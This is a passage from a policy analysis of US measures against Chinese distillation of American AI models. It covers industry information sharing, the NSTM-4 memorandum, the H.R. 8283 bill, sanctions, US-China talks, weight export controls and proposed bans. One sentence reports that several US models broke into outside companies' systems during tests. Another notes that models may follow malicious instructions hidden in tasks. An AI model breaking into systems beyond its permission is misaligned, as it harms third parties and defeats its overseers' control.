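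The US has solved a similar problem before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress protected such sharing by law the next year. Both CNAS and Just Security want the agencies to say the same about sharing information on distillation. CNAS also wants guidance on the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. The Act lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this exception covers routine sharing across an industry.

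Sharing warnings between companies raises a real antitrust concern. If Anthropic wrongly flags a start-up and passes the warning on, the start-up could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini in the same week. The companies' terms also forbid customers to build competing products, so the companies could use a sharing scheme to watch for new competitors. CNAS would exclude commercially sensitive information and legitimate users' personal details from what is shared. It would also be sensible to let flagged customers appeal to someone outside the companies.

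Smaller developers may need guidance on defences they can't design themselves. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on a proposal for NIST, the US standards agency, to produce such guidance. One of the bill's sponsors made the commercial argument that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Published guidance places little burden on honest users, but distillers can read it too.

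### The White House memorandum and the House bill

The US government's first formal step was NSTM-4, a memorandum that Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. In it he promised to share information with US developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". The memorandum placed no new obligation on anyone outside the government. The day after its release, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September advisory partly fulfilled the promises on information sharing and best practices.

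The promise of accountability remained vague. IAPS argued in a second memo that the White House should specify accountability mechanisms and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The November rule on rented chips has since tightened that access.

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. The government would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied them with false accounts. It would report to Congress 30 days later and update the report annually for three years. The bill would also create a public list of attackers and authorise, but not require, the president to freeze their property.

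Supporters considered adding the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. Hansen argues that a longer lead over China would give US developers more time to make their models safe, after several of those models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The longer lead would improve safety only if developers spent the extra months on it, and the bill's main provisions would not require this.

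The investigation is the easiest part of the bill to justify. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. A government report could supply some of that evidence with little burden on anyone else, but it would be slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first report would be due at the end of July, by which time Kimi K3 would be a year old.

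The public list is riskier. A news report from Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), describes two criticisms of the bill. Critics say its definition of an attack relies too heavily on breaches of the provider's terms, which are private contracts the company can rewrite at any time. They also say the bill requires too little evidence before the government names an attacker, so officials might just repeat what US developers tell them. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

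The misdated entries in the September advisory suggest that the worry about evidence is justified. Such mistakes are embarrassing in an advisory, but a similar mistake in a sanctions case could cut a company off from its customers and suppliers.

### The Entity List and sanctions

The threat that officials and commentators mention most often is placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. According to Zhou, as of mid-October 2026 the department had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the distillation allegations.

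A listing would do little to stop distillation. CNAS explains that the department doesn't treat cloud computing or a model's answers as items it can control through a listing, so a US company might still be free to answer a listed company's requests. Most of the named developers already lack permission to use those services. The most advanced chips already need a licence for any company with its headquarters in China. A listing would extend the restrictions to less advanced US products and considerably damage the company's reputation.

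Zhipu, one of the accused developers, provides a rough test of what an Entity List designation achieves. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 on the grounds that it had helped modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, by Anthropic's account, Zhipu was harvesting Claude's answers on a large scale, and its models kept improving. It might have done better still without the listing, which gave it no particular reason to stop distilling because the penalty was for other conduct. Even so, the case is evidence against the view that a listing will cripple a Chinese developer.

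Blocking sanctions are much more severe. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze a foreign company's US property and forbid Americans to deal with it. CNAS proposes using this power in stages. The government would first sanction the resellers and bar US companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. It would block the developers themselves only if they continued. Starting with resellers makes sense because selling stolen access is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation, but resellers are good at closing and reopening under another name.

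For a threat to deter a developer, its expected cost has to exceed the gain from copying:

chance of sanctions × cost of sanctions > gain from copying

If copying saves Moonshot $100 million and it sees a one-in-ten chance of sanctions, those sanctions would have to cost it more than $1 billion to deter it. Alibaba could easily lose that much because it has a large international business. A company that earns nearly all its money in China has less to lose from sanctions.

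Just Security defends the president's freedom to hold back because it lets the US offer to spare a company that stops. The same freedom lets a president drop the matter in exchange for soybean purchases or a trade deal, and Chinese developers presumably know this.

The restrictions would also burden American companies. Blocking sanctions could affect payments, hosting and licences, and Just Security acknowledges that they would raise hard questions for US companies, such as Cursor, with products built on Chinese open-weight models. H.R. 8283 would require cloud companies to check whether their customers had ties to listed developers, and industry groups have complained about the work this would create. Long notice periods and general licences, which permit whole categories of dealings, would reduce these effects but also weaken the sanctions.

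### The talks in Chengdu and after

China could do more than the US to shut down the resellers, many of which advertise on Chinese platforms such as Taobao and Xianyu, both owned by Alibaba. But at the July 2026 talks in Chengdu, Chinese regulators offered US officials no concrete commitments, even on intellectual-property theft.

Relations over the issue worsened in September, when China dismissed the claims in the US agencies' advisory (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The two governments still kept talking about AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"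 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

China seems unlikely to agree that distillation is theft, since Chinese policy encourages the technique. It might accept a narrower deal on stolen payment cards, stolen API keys and the people who sell them, because it could do so without changing its position on distillation. Such a deal would also hurt almost nobody with a legitimate interest. The US would need to offer something in return, and imposing harsh sanctions first would probably make the deal harder to get.

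### The export control on model weights

For a time, the US had a rule restricting the export of model weights. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, mainly to control where US chips could go. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with exceptions for companies from the US and its close allies. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. The threshold was high compared with the computation used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4% of that amount.

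The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 in the same document that restricted rented chips. The bureau notes that the government never enforced the rule, so the rule provides no evidence about whether a control on weights would have worked.

The export control on model weights had almost no bearing on distillation, because a distiller copies from a model's outputs and never receives the weights. Rescinding it therefore made distillation no easier. The control might have helped against theft by making US developers more careful about which foreign data centres held copies of the weights, although thieves would have ignored the licence requirement itself.

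A control on access to a model would cover distillation, but it can also cut off many people it isn't aimed at. The export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 left everyone, including American customers, without the model for almost three weeks.

### Would a ban on Chinese models reduce copying?

After Kimi K3, US policymakers turned their attention to the copies themselves. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By October, Zhou thought Washington was settling for technical defences, support for US competitors and bans on government purchases. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

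A general ban on Chinese models in the US would probably reduce copying only a little. Chinese developers would lose some of the money they earn from American customers, and with it some of their reason to build better models. But they would still want strong models for China and the rest of the world, and Claude's answers would be just as useful for building them. A ban could also remove a reason to stop distilling, because a company like Moonshot couldn't gain access to the US market by promising to stop.

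Such a ban is also a poor match for both the commercial and security arguments. It would protect US developers' prices from every Chinese model, including any that had learned nothing from Claude, and hostile users abroad could still download the same file. There are separate reasons to keep Chinese models out of sensitive government systems, such as the risk that they follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks, but those reasons would apply equally to a model that had never learned from a competitor.

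Most of the cost of banning Chinese models would fall on American customers, many of whom would have to pay more for a US model. Researchers would lose models whose internals they can study, and some defenders would lose tools they can run privately. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Thinking Machines' Inkling, for example, was built by an American developer but learned partly from Kimi, a Chinese model. Banning Inkling would penalize the developer for a legal choice, while exempting it would make the ban easy to get around.

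US companies may lose access to the best Chinese models anyway. Quartz reported that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign use of them.

### Punish the fraud or restrict the distillation?

A narrow rule, which Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj favour, would punish the methods distillers use to get access, including false identities, stolen keys and the resale of both. A broader rule would forbid anyone to train on a model's outputs without permission, however they got the outputs.

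The case for the narrow rule is partly practical. Providers can see false accounts, but they usually can't see how the answers are used. Laws against fraud and hacking already cover some of this conduct, and the rule doesn't affect academics and small companies that use other models' outputs through accounts in their own names. It also avoids the question of whether a model trained on documents cleaned up by another company's tool is "distilled".

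Supporters of a broader rule can reply that the harm they fear doesn't depend on fraud. A copied model that helps a hostile military helps it just as much if the developer paid honestly for every token. A rule against fraud would also miss a developer that buys saved conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, and would give others a reason to do the same. It could also apply to Chinese students who pose no threat but use a reseller for their homework.

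The critics described by 何 suggest requiring both elements, deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. The three rules would treat typical cases differently:

| Conduct | Fraud alone | Distillation without permission | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory harvests reasoning through thousands of false accounts | covered | covered | covered |
| A student in China writes an essay through a reseller | possibly covered | not covered | not covered |
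| A US start-up trains a competing model under its own name, against the terms | not covered | covered | not covered |
| An academic distils a small model for a paper, against the terms | not covered | covered | not covered |
| A developer buys saved conversations from a vendor | usually not covered | covered | usually not covered |

The combined test suits sanctions best because it covers the large campaigns but not the student, the start-up or the academic. It leaves the start-up's conduct to contract law, which is reasonable for a commercial dispute between two American companies. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover a developer that buys saved conversations. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by also covering anyone who knowingly buys data that someone else obtained by fraud, much as the law treats buyers of stolen goods. The government would then have to prove what the buyer knew,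 which will be difficult when the buyer and the vendor are both in China.
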